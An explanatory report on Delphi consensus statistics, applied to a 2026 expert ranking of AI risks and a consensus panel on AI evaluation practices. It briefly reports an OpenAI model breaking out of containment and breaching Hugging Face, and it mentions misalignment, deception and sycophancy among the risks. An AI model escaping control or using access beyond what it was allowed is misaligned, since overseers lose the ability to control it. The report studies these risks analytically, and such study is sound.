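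An example in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* shows that a finding of consensus can depend on the rule used, even when a statement's overall rank stays the same. Panellists rated their agreement with eight statements and ranked them by importance. For one statement, the share who chose "agree" was 55%, 100% and 67% over three rounds, and the share who chose either "agree" or "strongly agree" was 82%, 100% and 92%. An 80% rule based on both answers would therefore show consensus in every round, but a 70% rule based on "agree" alone would show it only in round two. The statement ranked fourth in importance throughout, although in the last round individual panellists placed it anywhere from third to eighth.

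### Mean, median or share

To rank items, organisers need a single number for each. The usual objection to the mean is that rating scales are ordinal, meaning they show which of two answers is higher but not by how much. Taking a mean assumes that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 1 to 2. Suppose the panellists in the example consider the step up to "essential" twice as large as the others, so the organisers count each 5 as a 6. A's mean rises to 4.7 and C's to 4.6, so A overtakes C although nobody has changed an answer.

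The steps on a rating scale can be very unequal. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used for AI risks, "substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, while "severe" harm went up to a million deaths. They ranked the risks by mean severity, but this mean cannot be converted into an expected number of deaths.

The median doesn't depend on the size of the steps between points on the scale. On a five-point scale, however, it can only be a whole number or halfway between two whole numbers, which gives nine possible values. A list of 24 items must therefore contain many ties, and the organisers need another statistic to break them.

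The choice of statistic may matter less in practice than the ten-panellist example suggests. Webbe and colleagues ranked the outcomes in their two studies by mean, by median, and by the number of panellists who gave a high score. All the rankings correlated above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, and they agreed best on the top outcomes. For 95% of outcomes, the ranks by mean and by median were within about 21 places of each other, which leaves room for large shifts in a list of about 100. The choice of statistic should therefore matter less if organisers publish a top ten than if they publish every position. Webbe and colleagues found that the choice of consensus rule had a much larger effect.

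A ranking by any statistic also leaves out the size of the gaps between items. The knee replacement study partly dealt with this by dividing its recommendations into categories. Within the highest category, it ranked them by the share of respondents who had called them very important.

### Composite scores

When organisers ask for ratings of each item's importance and tractability (how much progress a given effort would bring), they may combine the two into a composite score. In a one-off survey about AI research topics, which was not a Delphi, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025, *Expert Survey*) multiplied each topic's mean importance by its mean tractability, both on a scale from 1 to 5, and called the result the topic's "promise".

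Multiplying importance by tractability favours topics with balanced ratings. A topic rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, while a topic rated 4 for both scores 16. Adding the ratings would give both topics 8. O'Brien and colleagues chose the product because they wanted a topic to do well on both questions. With a sum, high importance can make up more easily for low tractability, which may suit a funder willing to back difficult projects.

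The score also depends on whether multiplying or averaging comes first. Suppose one expert rates a topic 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5. Each expert's product is 5, so the mean product is 5. But the mean rating on each question is 3, and multiplying these means gives 9. Both experts think the topic is a poor choice, for opposite reasons, and the higher score matches neither opinion. If the first expert instead gives two 5s and the second gives two 1s, the mean product is 13, while the product of the means is still 9.

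The difference between the two methods is the covariance, a measure of how far the two ratings rise and fall together across experts:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

The covariance is −4 in the first case and +4 in the second, so a published product of means cannot show whether the same experts considered a topic both important and tractable.

The product of O'Brien and colleagues' two ratings is also hard to interpret, because the ratings record how strongly experts agreed with two statements. Multiplying a 10% chance by a loss of $100 billion gives an expected loss of $10 billion because both numbers measure real quantities, which levels of agreement do not. One of the statements was that solving a topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. An expert who is sure that solving them would cut the risk by a fifth and another who is sure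 of a cut of nine-tenths may both answer "strongly agree".

A ranking by products also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 5 and 1 have a product of 5, which is higher than the product of two 2s, 4. If the organisers number the same five answers from 0 to 4, the first pair becomes 4 × 0 = 0 and the second becomes 1 × 1 = 1, so the order reverses. Renumbering would not change a ranking by sums. Organisers who rank by products should therefore report whether a different numbering changes the order.

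A score that multiplies two mean ratings can also be fragile when only a few experts gave those ratings. O'Brien and colleagues' top-ranked topic, on how AI abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, the product of a mean importance of 5.00 from three experts and a mean tractability of 4.25 from four. If a fourth expert had rated its importance at 3, the score would have fallen to about 19.1 and the topic would have tied for fourth place.

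Organisers can give more weight to the question they care about more. In a sum, counting importance twice breaks the tie between the two topics above. The topic rated 5 and 3 gets 13 points, and the topic rated 4 and 4 gets 12. In a product, doubling the importance ratings doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so the weight must be an exponent to affect the ranking. Squaring importance gives the first topic 75 and the second 64.

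A Delphi panel can also set the weights, but its members may have a stake in them. In *Determining the Criteria and Their Weights for Medical Schools' Ranking*, Mojtahedzadeh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2016) asked the deans of 38 public medical schools in Iran to correct a proposed set of criteria and weights for ranking their schools. After two rounds, all the schools accepted 13 criteria and 30 more detailed indicators. Mojtahedzadeh and colleagues argue that this makes the ranking more acceptable to universities, which seems likely. But every dean had a reason to favour the criteria on which their own school did well. AI companies would have the same incentive if they helped set the weights for a ranking of AI companies.

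Panellists can be weighted too, and some methodologists would give more influence to those with greater expertise or confidence. Khodyakov and colleagues report the objections that expertise is hard to measure reliably and that confident people are not more accurate. The usual advice is to count everyone equally unless there is evidence that weighting has improved results on similar tasks.

### Measuring agreement on the whole ranking

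Consensus rules test one item at a time. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or Kendall's W, measures how similarly the panellists rank the whole list. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that everyone has put the items in the same order. Researchers rarely use it: Schifano and Niederberger found measures of this type in only six of their 287 studies. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of panellists, n is the number of items, and S measures how far apart the items' rank totals are.

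Suppose three panellists rank four items. The first ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, the second 1, 3, 2, 4, and the third 2, 1, 3, 4. The ranks add up to 4 for the first item, 6 for the second, 8 for the third and 12 for the fourth. The average total is 7.5, so the differences from the average are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5. Squaring and adding them gives S = 35. Then W = 12 × 35 / (9 × 60) = 420 / 540, or about 0.78. If all three had given the same ranking, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, S would have been 45, and W would have been 1.

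How strongly a W of 0.78 indicates agreement depends partly on the size of the panel. If three people ranked four items at random, their W would average 0.33 and would be 0.78 or higher about 5% of the time. In a large panel, even very weak agreement can be statistically significant. If 100 panellists ranked 24 items, a W of 0.05 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but one panellist's ranking would be almost no help in predicting another's.

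W measures agreement on the order of items, so it can also differ from the consensus rules. If one panellist rates four items 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1, W is 1 because the order is the same, even though they rated every item differently. If everyone rates every item 4, the panel passes any test of closeness, but W has no order to measure. Ratings usually contain many ties, which require a correction to the formula. A low W doesn't show the type of disagreement. Two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings give a W of 0, even though each camp is unanimous. Comparing the rankings of two separate panels is a different problem, because W describes agreement among individuals.

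### Why agreement does not show that the panel is right

Organisers calculate all of these statistics from the panel's answers alone. If every panellist overestimates a danger by the same amount, the interquartile range is as narrow and W as high as if they had all been right.

The way organisers prepare the items can produce agreement. When the reviewer asked why the experts had disagreed so little, Aczel and colleagues pointed to a preparatory round in which the experts had commented on a draft of the guidance and then been able to edit it. The items the experts finally rated therefore already contained many of their own suggestions. This probably improved the guidance, but it makes the high ratings weaker evidence that other specialists would approve of it. Vague wording also produces agreement. Nearly every expert would support an item such as "developers should test their models thoroughly",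 even those who disagree about which tests to run and who should run them.

Webbe and colleagues tried to find out which consensus rule picks the right items by comparing each rule's selections with the final lists from the same two studies, which those studies' researchers had settled at meetings after the last round. These lists were the best standard they had, but they acknowledge that the original rules had influenced them. They scored each rule from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The rule that did best on newborn care scored 0.92 there but only 0.34 on gastroschisis, where it was the second worst of the nine. So even with a generous standard of correctness, they could not identify a rule that organisers should always use.

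Low agreement does not show that a panel is wrong, either. The three panellists who gave practice A a 1 or a 2 may know of a problem that the other seven have overlooked. The ratings cannot show whether they do, but the critics' rationales might.

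## What did the 2026 panel of 272 experts say about AI risks?

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to judge the same 24 AI risks in several ways, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the question. They ran three rounds, one a month, from September to November 2025. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries, and most worked in universities or other research organisations. Of these panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. In the later rounds, the questionnaire was pre-filled with each panellist's earlier answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data, the analysis or the reporting.

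For each risk in a field they knew, panellists estimated how severe the harm would be, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it. Every panellist was also asked which three of the 24 risks worried them most.

### What counted as a catastrophe

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, explains that panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, based on how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. An expert who was certain of substantial harm would put all 100 points on that level, and one who had no idea which level was most likely might put 20 on each.

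They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
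|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

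Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in at least one area. A loss of $100 billion over five years averages $20 billion a year worldwide. One panellist, writing about discrimination by AI systems, doubted that pragmatic mitigations could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. On that reasoning, biased decisions about loans and jobs could add up to a "catastrophe" even if people wouldn't call any single event catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may have concentrated on the area that was easiest to quantify, such as money.

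The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Six experts who piloted the questionnaire thought this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

The question also doesn't specify whether a level describes one event or all the harm over five years. Dividing 100 points among the levels makes sense for the total harm or the worst event, but less sense for events in general, because fraud, for example, could easily cause minor, substantial and severe losses in the same five years.

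### A near-tie at the top

To get a mean severity, Saeri and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted them by the points. An expert who gives 50 points to "substantial" and 50 to "severe" has a mean of 3.5. Averaging across experts produced this top five under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
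| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. Competitive dynamics refers to companies or countries racing to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. False information covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently; deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

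The order of the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. If the experts on false information had each moved five of their 100 points up one level, false information would have tied with the top three.

The five differ more clearly in their chance of catastrophe. The intervals, which are 9 to 13 percentage points wide, show how much each average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts on dangerous capabilities and on false information were two independent groups, the margin of error on the difference between their averages would be about 6.6 points. The actual difference is 8.7 points, so it is probably not just chance. The 4.9-point difference between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could be due to chance.

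Risks with similar means can have very different chances of catastrophe. If all the points for one risk are on "substantial", and the points for another are split equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic", both have a mean of 3, but the chance of catastrophe is zero for the first and 50% for the second. False information is a mild example of the first type because its high mean depends less on the "catastrophic" level.

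False information drops out of the top five when the risks are sorted by chance of catastrophe. Misalignment, in which AI systems act against the goals or values of the people who build and use them, was at about 17%, and governance failure at about 14%. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern*, the study's interactive results page, sorts risks by the catastrophic share unless the reader switches to mean severity. It labels this share the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", which is misleading because nobody had to choose a single level. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points experts gave to the catastrophic level, not the share of experts who predicted a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) also confused the two measures, by presenting the five risks with the highest mean severity as the most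 likely catastrophes.

The leading risks also overlap. If a company rushed to release a model that can design a pathogen, and a terrorist used it to start an epidemic, the case could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which are three of the top five risks. Saeri and colleagues accept that a case like this plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". When a list contains both causes and their effects, experts will tend to rate them similarly.

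### Eighteen risks above 10%

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below it.

The panel did not estimate the overall chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes, and the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), tells readers not to aggregate the figures. A combined figure would depend almost entirely on how the catastrophes are related. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all the same event under different names, it could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%.

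A second release, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), was less careful. In it, Michael Noetel, another of the study's leaders, said the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The experts didn't give that figure, though it follows from their answers, because the chance of any catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of a particular one. Noetel also named governance failure among their top priorities, although it was not in the top five for severity or for concern.

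Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said in both releases that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at this level intolerable. The paper makes a similar argument, citing US dam safety guidelines. However, engineers can inspect a dam and study how similar dams have failed, whereas the panel's percentages are uncalibrated beliefs. The comparison shows how worried these experts are, but it can't establish that AI exceeds a limit designed for measured risks.

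With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%. Mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points.

The ranking changes again in this scenario. Competitive dynamics, one of the three risks tied for first in mean severity, fell from about 17% to 7%. Environmental harm, which was not in the original top five, became one of the highest-ranked risks. One panellist argued that large models and data centres will keep consuming energy and straining resources.

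A large fall may not mean that a risk is easy to reduce. Panellists may have thought that precautions were already under way, and a high starting figure has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues described the scenario in a single sentence, so panellists may also have had different precautions in mind. They kept it general because a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers to a number that even experts would struggle to interpret.

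### Different experts rated different risks

Panellists rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, on average about eight of the 24. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (the difficulty of explaining how AI systems reach their decisions).

This kept uninformed guesses out of the results, but it also means that two risks may have different ratings only because different experts rated them. Suppose two risks are equally dangerous, but the experts on the first are pessimists who would give almost any risk a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, while the experts on the second give theirs 10%. In the published results, the first risk would look twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

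Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about their own field. If specialists in every field exaggerated equally, the percentages would be too high but the order of the risks would still be right. The order becomes less reliable if some fields attract more worried people than others, which seems likely. For example, people may work on AI weapons because they fear them, but study transparency because it is an interesting technical problem.

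The problem is worse when fewer experts rate a risk. If one of the 34 experts on environmental harm put all 100 points on catastrophe, that would contribute 2.9 percentage points to the average. Without those points, the 12% average under pragmatic mitigations would fall below the 10% line. In a group of 163, one expert could contribute at most 0.6 points.

Organisers can reduce this problem by having everyone rate a few of the same risks, which would reveal who is generally pessimistic. This panel's data are public, so researchers could compare two risks using only the people who rated both. That would remove the effect of general pessimism, but not of pessimism limited to people's own specialties.

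### What worried the whole panel

Every panellist saw all 24 risks and chose up to three as top concerns, so the same group of people considered each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of panellists chose it. It was followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Loss of consensus reality means that personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. All five were well above the roughly 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had chosen three at random.

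Only three of these risks were also in the top five for mean severity. The largest reported difference was for overreliance (people trusting or depending on AI too much), which ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside a panellist's field may come to mind more easily, or that the severity scale misses some of what people worry about. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because its definition includes emotional dependence, reduced autonomy and weaker social ties, which none of the ten areas of harm covers directly. A panellist could therefore be very worried about overreliance and still rate its severity as low. But the two questions differ in both wording and raters, so the rankings alone can't confirm either explanation.

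If the organisers had merged the closely related items "disinformation" and "loss of consensus reality", the combined item would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people had chosen both. It would have ranked first unless a large share had chosen both.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Panellists also rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and for responsibility. Vulnerability combined an actor's exposure to a risk with how badly it would be hurt. Responsibility combined an actor's duty to address the risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm.

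The panel's median vulnerability ratings for AI users and people affected by AI decisions were 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. The ratings for companies that provide data and computing power were mostly 2. The median responsibility ratings for developers of general-purpose AI and for governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, were 4 or 5 on most risks, while those for people affected by AI decisions were usually 2 or 3. Of the 14 economic sectors, the panel considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

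Saeri and colleagues infer that incentives are misaligned, because the actors who could prevent harm are not the ones who would suffer most from it. They add that this is normal in industries such as aviation, where passengers depend on manufacturers and regulators. But they think AI lacks an equally developed system of enforcement and legal liability to make up for it.

The paper gives three different versions of its consensus rule for these ratings. The methods section requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. A supplement lowers the second figure to 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition. Suppose 100 panellists rate an actor, with 30 choosing 3, 55 choosing 4 and 15 choosing 5. The median is 4, and every rating is within one point of it, but only 55% are exactly on it. The panel would have reached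 consensus under the rules in the captions and the supplement, but not under the rule in the methods section.

Agreement was strongest at the extremes. For actors' vulnerability, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those rated moderately vulnerable. The consensus rule may explain part of this difference. A median of 5 means that at least about half of the ratings are 5s, so the requirement for 50% or 60% of ratings to fall exactly on the median is already nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't require as many 3s. The rule's other condition, which counts ratings within one point of the median, is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only 4s and 5s count, while 2s, 3s and 4s all count at a median of 3.

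According to Saeri and colleagues, disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts and disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. The panellists' comments support this. One thought that users should be more responsible than developers for discrimination, and argued that knife-makers would end up making blunt knives if society blamed them for stabbings. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

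There was no consensus rule for severity, because panellists divided their points among several levels instead of giving one rating. They disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe. The disagreement was greater for risks without past cases to learn from, including dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which are both among the five highest-ranked risks.

### Limitations and criticism

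The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. They describe the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose test, since an estimate of 20% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 2% to 100%.

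Some categories are also very broad. The weapons and cyberattacks category, for example, includes both national weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, which call for different responses. The scale did not fit AI welfare at all, which is the risk that AI systems could be harmed. Panellists had to adapt the human rights column to rate it, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against concluding from its low ratings that panellists thought it unimportant.

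The ratings also date from late 2025. The panellists gave their final answers eight months before Axios covered the study in July 2026. By then, an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

Published criticism is scarce. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may have only become associated with the dangers without increasing them. Slattery had not replied as of July 2026. One panellist had raised a similar problem during the study by asking whether "harm" meant all harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

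The objection is strongest for risks such as inequality and cybercrime, which would do a lot of damage even without AI. It hardly applies to harm from misaligned AI systems, since none of that harm could happen without AI. It would have been clearer to ask panellists how much more harm they expected because of AI.

### Which precautions work?

The study ranked risks but did not ask which mitigations would reduce them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking therefore reflects perceived danger, not where effort would do the most good. A regulator might reasonably address a moderate risk that is easy to reduce before a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

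They call for another Delphi panel to rate possible mitigations for effectiveness and tractability, but there is no public sign that it has begun. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists a taxonomy of mitigations and a survey on emerging risks and mitigations among the group's projects, but no such panel. Burnham reports that Slattery is working on an AI Risk Index, which will compare what experts recommend with what companies and governments do.

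RAND has completed a Delphi study on part of the question. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about legal and policy measures that might make an AI catastrophe less likely. The study appeared in March 2026, three months before the risk ranking.

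## Which evaluation practices did four stakeholder groups agree on?

Many precautions against dangerous AI only work if somebody can measure the danger. A company that promises to hold back a model with advanced hacking skills has to test for those skills, and a regulator has to decide whether to trust the results. The Evals Consensus project used a Delphi panel to identify minimum practices for running and reporting such tests that people in these different positions would accept.

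The AI Evaluation Digest, a monthly newsletter, announced the project in February 2026. The organisers had preregistered their protocol, and readers could volunteer through the project's website. By June the organisers had held a public consultation, run the panel and published their first guidance. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance covers how evaluators construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations.

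This account of the panel is second-hand, taken from a summary reposted on Digg, a link-sharing site. A two-round panel of 121 people considered 32 practices and 109 more detailed sub-items. They reached consensus on 27 of the practices (84%) and 73 of the sub-items (67%).

Agreement was therefore weaker on the details, as one would expect if vague wording makes agreement easier. But part of the gap could arise because sub-items failed along with the practices they belonged to. If the five failed practices had an average number of sub-items, they had about 17 between them. If all 17 failed, 73 of the other 92 passed, or 79%. Even then, the panel would have failed to agree on about a fifth of the details of practices it had accepted.

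### The groups and the list

The organisers divided the panel into four stakeholder groups:

- academics and civil society
- AI companies and industry
- auditors and third-party evaluators
- AI safety institutes and regulators

If the groups were equal in size, each would have had about 30 members, but their sizes may have differed. Each group also combines people with different jobs. For example, an AI safety institute runs tests, while a regulator may only read the results. Averaging within a group can hide disagreement. If 16 of a group's 20 academics and 2 of its 10 campaigners support a practice, the group's support is 60%, even though most of the campaigners don't support it.

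The list of practices probably grew out of a review of published advice. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe such a review in *Evaluation Cards* and say its findings feed into a Delphi on evaluation standards. One of the paper's co-authors also works at Evals Consensus, and another, David Manheim, is its head of methodology, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Reuel and colleagues started with 748 papers, kept 52 published from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers sorted the recommendations independently. Where each recommendation could have only one label, their agreement was between 0.865 and 0.895, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers therefore sorted consistently, but their agreement doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations.

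A review of papers that propose evaluation practices will mostly find practices favoured by people who write such papers, and is less likely to find companies' own methods. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, found that companies rely heavily on internal evaluations and rarely share them. The list could therefore be missing a useful method that several companies use but none has described publicly. Companies could have mentioned such a method in the public consultation, but only if they were willing to reveal it.

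### What the agreed practices require

One of the main practices the groups agreed on is defining what an evaluation measures. "Hacking ability" could mean answering multiple-choice questions about computer security or breaking into a practice network, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. According to a preprint discussed in the June Digest, sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is several distinct tendencies. A test of whether a model accepts a user's false belief may therefore reveal little about whether it flatters the user's poetry.

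The name of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) isn't enough of a definition either. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and trace it to the model's accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500. A reader who took the score to cover all of MATH would misunderstand it.

The groups also agreed that evaluators should state the threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what access and resources. For example, if a chatbot refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, that is reassuring when the threat is an amateur using the public website, but it is little evidence of safety against a skilled group that has obtained a copy of the model and can remove its safeguards. For models that anyone can download, a RAND preprint described in the June Digest therefore proposes testing without the usual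 surrounding safeguards.

The panel also agreed that evaluators should quantify uncertainty. If a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If a second model completes 66, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a report that gives only the two scores makes the second model look clearly better.

The usual calculation also assumes that every task adds new information. The June Digest reports that Google DeepMind researchers found 740 near-duplicate questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and that 212 of these were exact copies. A model that answers one copy correctly will usually answer the other correctly too, so counting both makes the result look more certain than it is.

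More complicated tests have more sources of uncertainty. Anka Reuel, who led the work on *Evaluation Cards*, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several AI agents working together. Repeating a test shows how much its results vary, but this can be expensive if each run takes an agent many hours.

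An evaluator can follow much of this advice by writing a few more paragraphs. Such different groups may have agreed partly because a company can define its test and state its threat model without delaying a release or letting an outsider inspect anything.

### Two thresholds

The panel defined consensus using two thresholds, at least 50% support in every group and more than 70% support in at least two groups. Presumably a practice had to meet both. If either had been enough, a practice with 71% support in two groups and none in the others would have counted as a consensus, as would one on which every group was evenly divided.

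The table shows how the rule works for four possible results. The averages assume groups of equal size.

| Support in the four groups | Average | At least 50% in every group? | Above 70% in two groups? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 85%, 55%, 45% | 69% | No | Yes | Fails |
| 68%, 68%, 68%, 68% | 68% | Yes | No | Fails |
| 75%, 72%, 50%, 50% | 62% | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 71%, 71%, 0%, 0% | 36% | No | Yes | Fails |

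The practice in the first row has more support overall than the one in the third row, but it fails because one group is five points short. That result is reasonable for publishing guidance that no group mostly rejects, but poor for finding the practices with the most support.

The rule lets any one group block a practice, and in a small group it takes fewer people to do so. If the industry group had only 20 members and 11 of them did not support a practice, it would fail even if all 101 other panellists supported it. Overall support would be 91%, but support within the industry group would be 45%, which is below the threshold. Small groups can also help a practice to pass. If two groups of 50 were evenly split, and eight people were in favour in each of two smaller groups of 11 and 10, the practice would pass with the support of 66 people out of 121, or 55%.

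Chance also affects the result. Suppose each group is a random sample of 30 from a larger pool of experts, and 75% of each pool supports a practice. The practice would still fail in about one panel in ten, because fewer than two groups would exceed 70% support. A practice that narrowly failed may therefore have as much support in the wider field as one that narrowly passed.

The frailty study mentioned earlier required every group to reach the same threshold. The Evals Consensus rule is less strict, since it lets two groups be lukewarm as long as neither is mostly opposed. The Evals Consensus protocol was preregistered, so readers should be able to check whether the organisers chose these numbers before seeing the ratings.

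### The practices that failed

Five practices failed, and the groups were notably split on two of them, piloting and externally verifiable readiness checks. Before the real run, a pilot can reveal faults such as a task with two correct answers or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer because of an extra space. A readiness check confirms that an evaluation can start, for example that the tasks are final and the scoring works. The check is externally verifiable if people outside the organisation can confirm this themselves.

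Preregistration of evaluations also reportedly fell short, although support for including it was growing. All three practices concern what evaluators do before they have results, and their absence is hard to notice in a finished report.

The organisers attribute the split to incentives. AI companies were reportedly the reluctant side on externally verifiable checks, and they have clear reasons to dislike them. A failed check could delay a product or embarrass the company, and an outside verifier may learn about an unreleased model. The secrecy described in *Between Rigor and Reality* fits this explanation. Reuel and colleagues' findings fit it too. They compared reports in which a developer and an outside party each described its tests, and found that outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields readers need to reproduce a result, while developers filled in 0.0%.

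Another, more innocent explanation for the difference is that outside evaluators may more often use shared testing software that records the settings automatically, while companies use their own tools and publish only the scores. Even the outside evaluators left out most of the information.

Auditors have incentives too. They could earn money from a rule that requires outside verification, but they also depend on AI companies for access and contracts, and NPR describes a lopsided relationship with possible conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore have a financial reason to vote either way, so financial incentives don't explain much about how auditors voted.

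The time a pilot takes may matter as much as secrecy. Suppose each pilot takes three days. An academic who runs two evaluations a year would spend six days on pilots, while a company that repeats an evaluation for 40 versions of its models would spend 120 if it had to pilot every run. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle in which companies test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. A pilot in each cycle would slow that process even if the company had nothing to hide.

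The way companies design their tests adds to the problem. According to *Between Rigor and Reality*, they often keep updating their internal evaluations with user activity records and red-teaming findings. Because these tests are never final, their designers may not know when to do a readiness check, whereas the right time is obvious for a benchmark that an academic publishes once and then leaves alone.

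Reuel and colleagues want much more openness, but they also had practical doubts about these practices. Their evaluation cards are standard records of what is publicly known about a test and its results. They left out pilots and commitments made before a run because published documents usually don't include this information. They argue that requiring evaluators to enter it by hand would recreate the burden that discouraged people from using earlier reporting tools, and they think preregistration systems are a better place to record it. Even researchers without a company's interests can therefore find these practices hard to require of everyone.

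Ambiguous wording may also explain some of the split. A pilot may mean trying five questions on an old model to one panellist and a full rehearsal with a written report to another. "Externally verifiable" could refer to a dated file in a public registry or to an auditor with access to the company's computers. If company staff imagined the auditor and academics imagined the file, they would have voted differently even if they agreed about both.

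A broad rule can also fail to win agreement when a narrower one would succeed. The AI Evaluation Digest describes an article in *Science*, by experts from the EU's AI Office and other institutions, on how to keep evaluations proportionate. They propose first asking whether an evaluation is suitable and necessary, then weighing its burden against its effectiveness. The same reasoning could apply to pilots. A pilot is easy to justify for a new and expensive test of AI agents, but not for a repeat run of a standard quiz. Panellists who would support piloting new tests might therefore reject an item that seemed to cover all tests.

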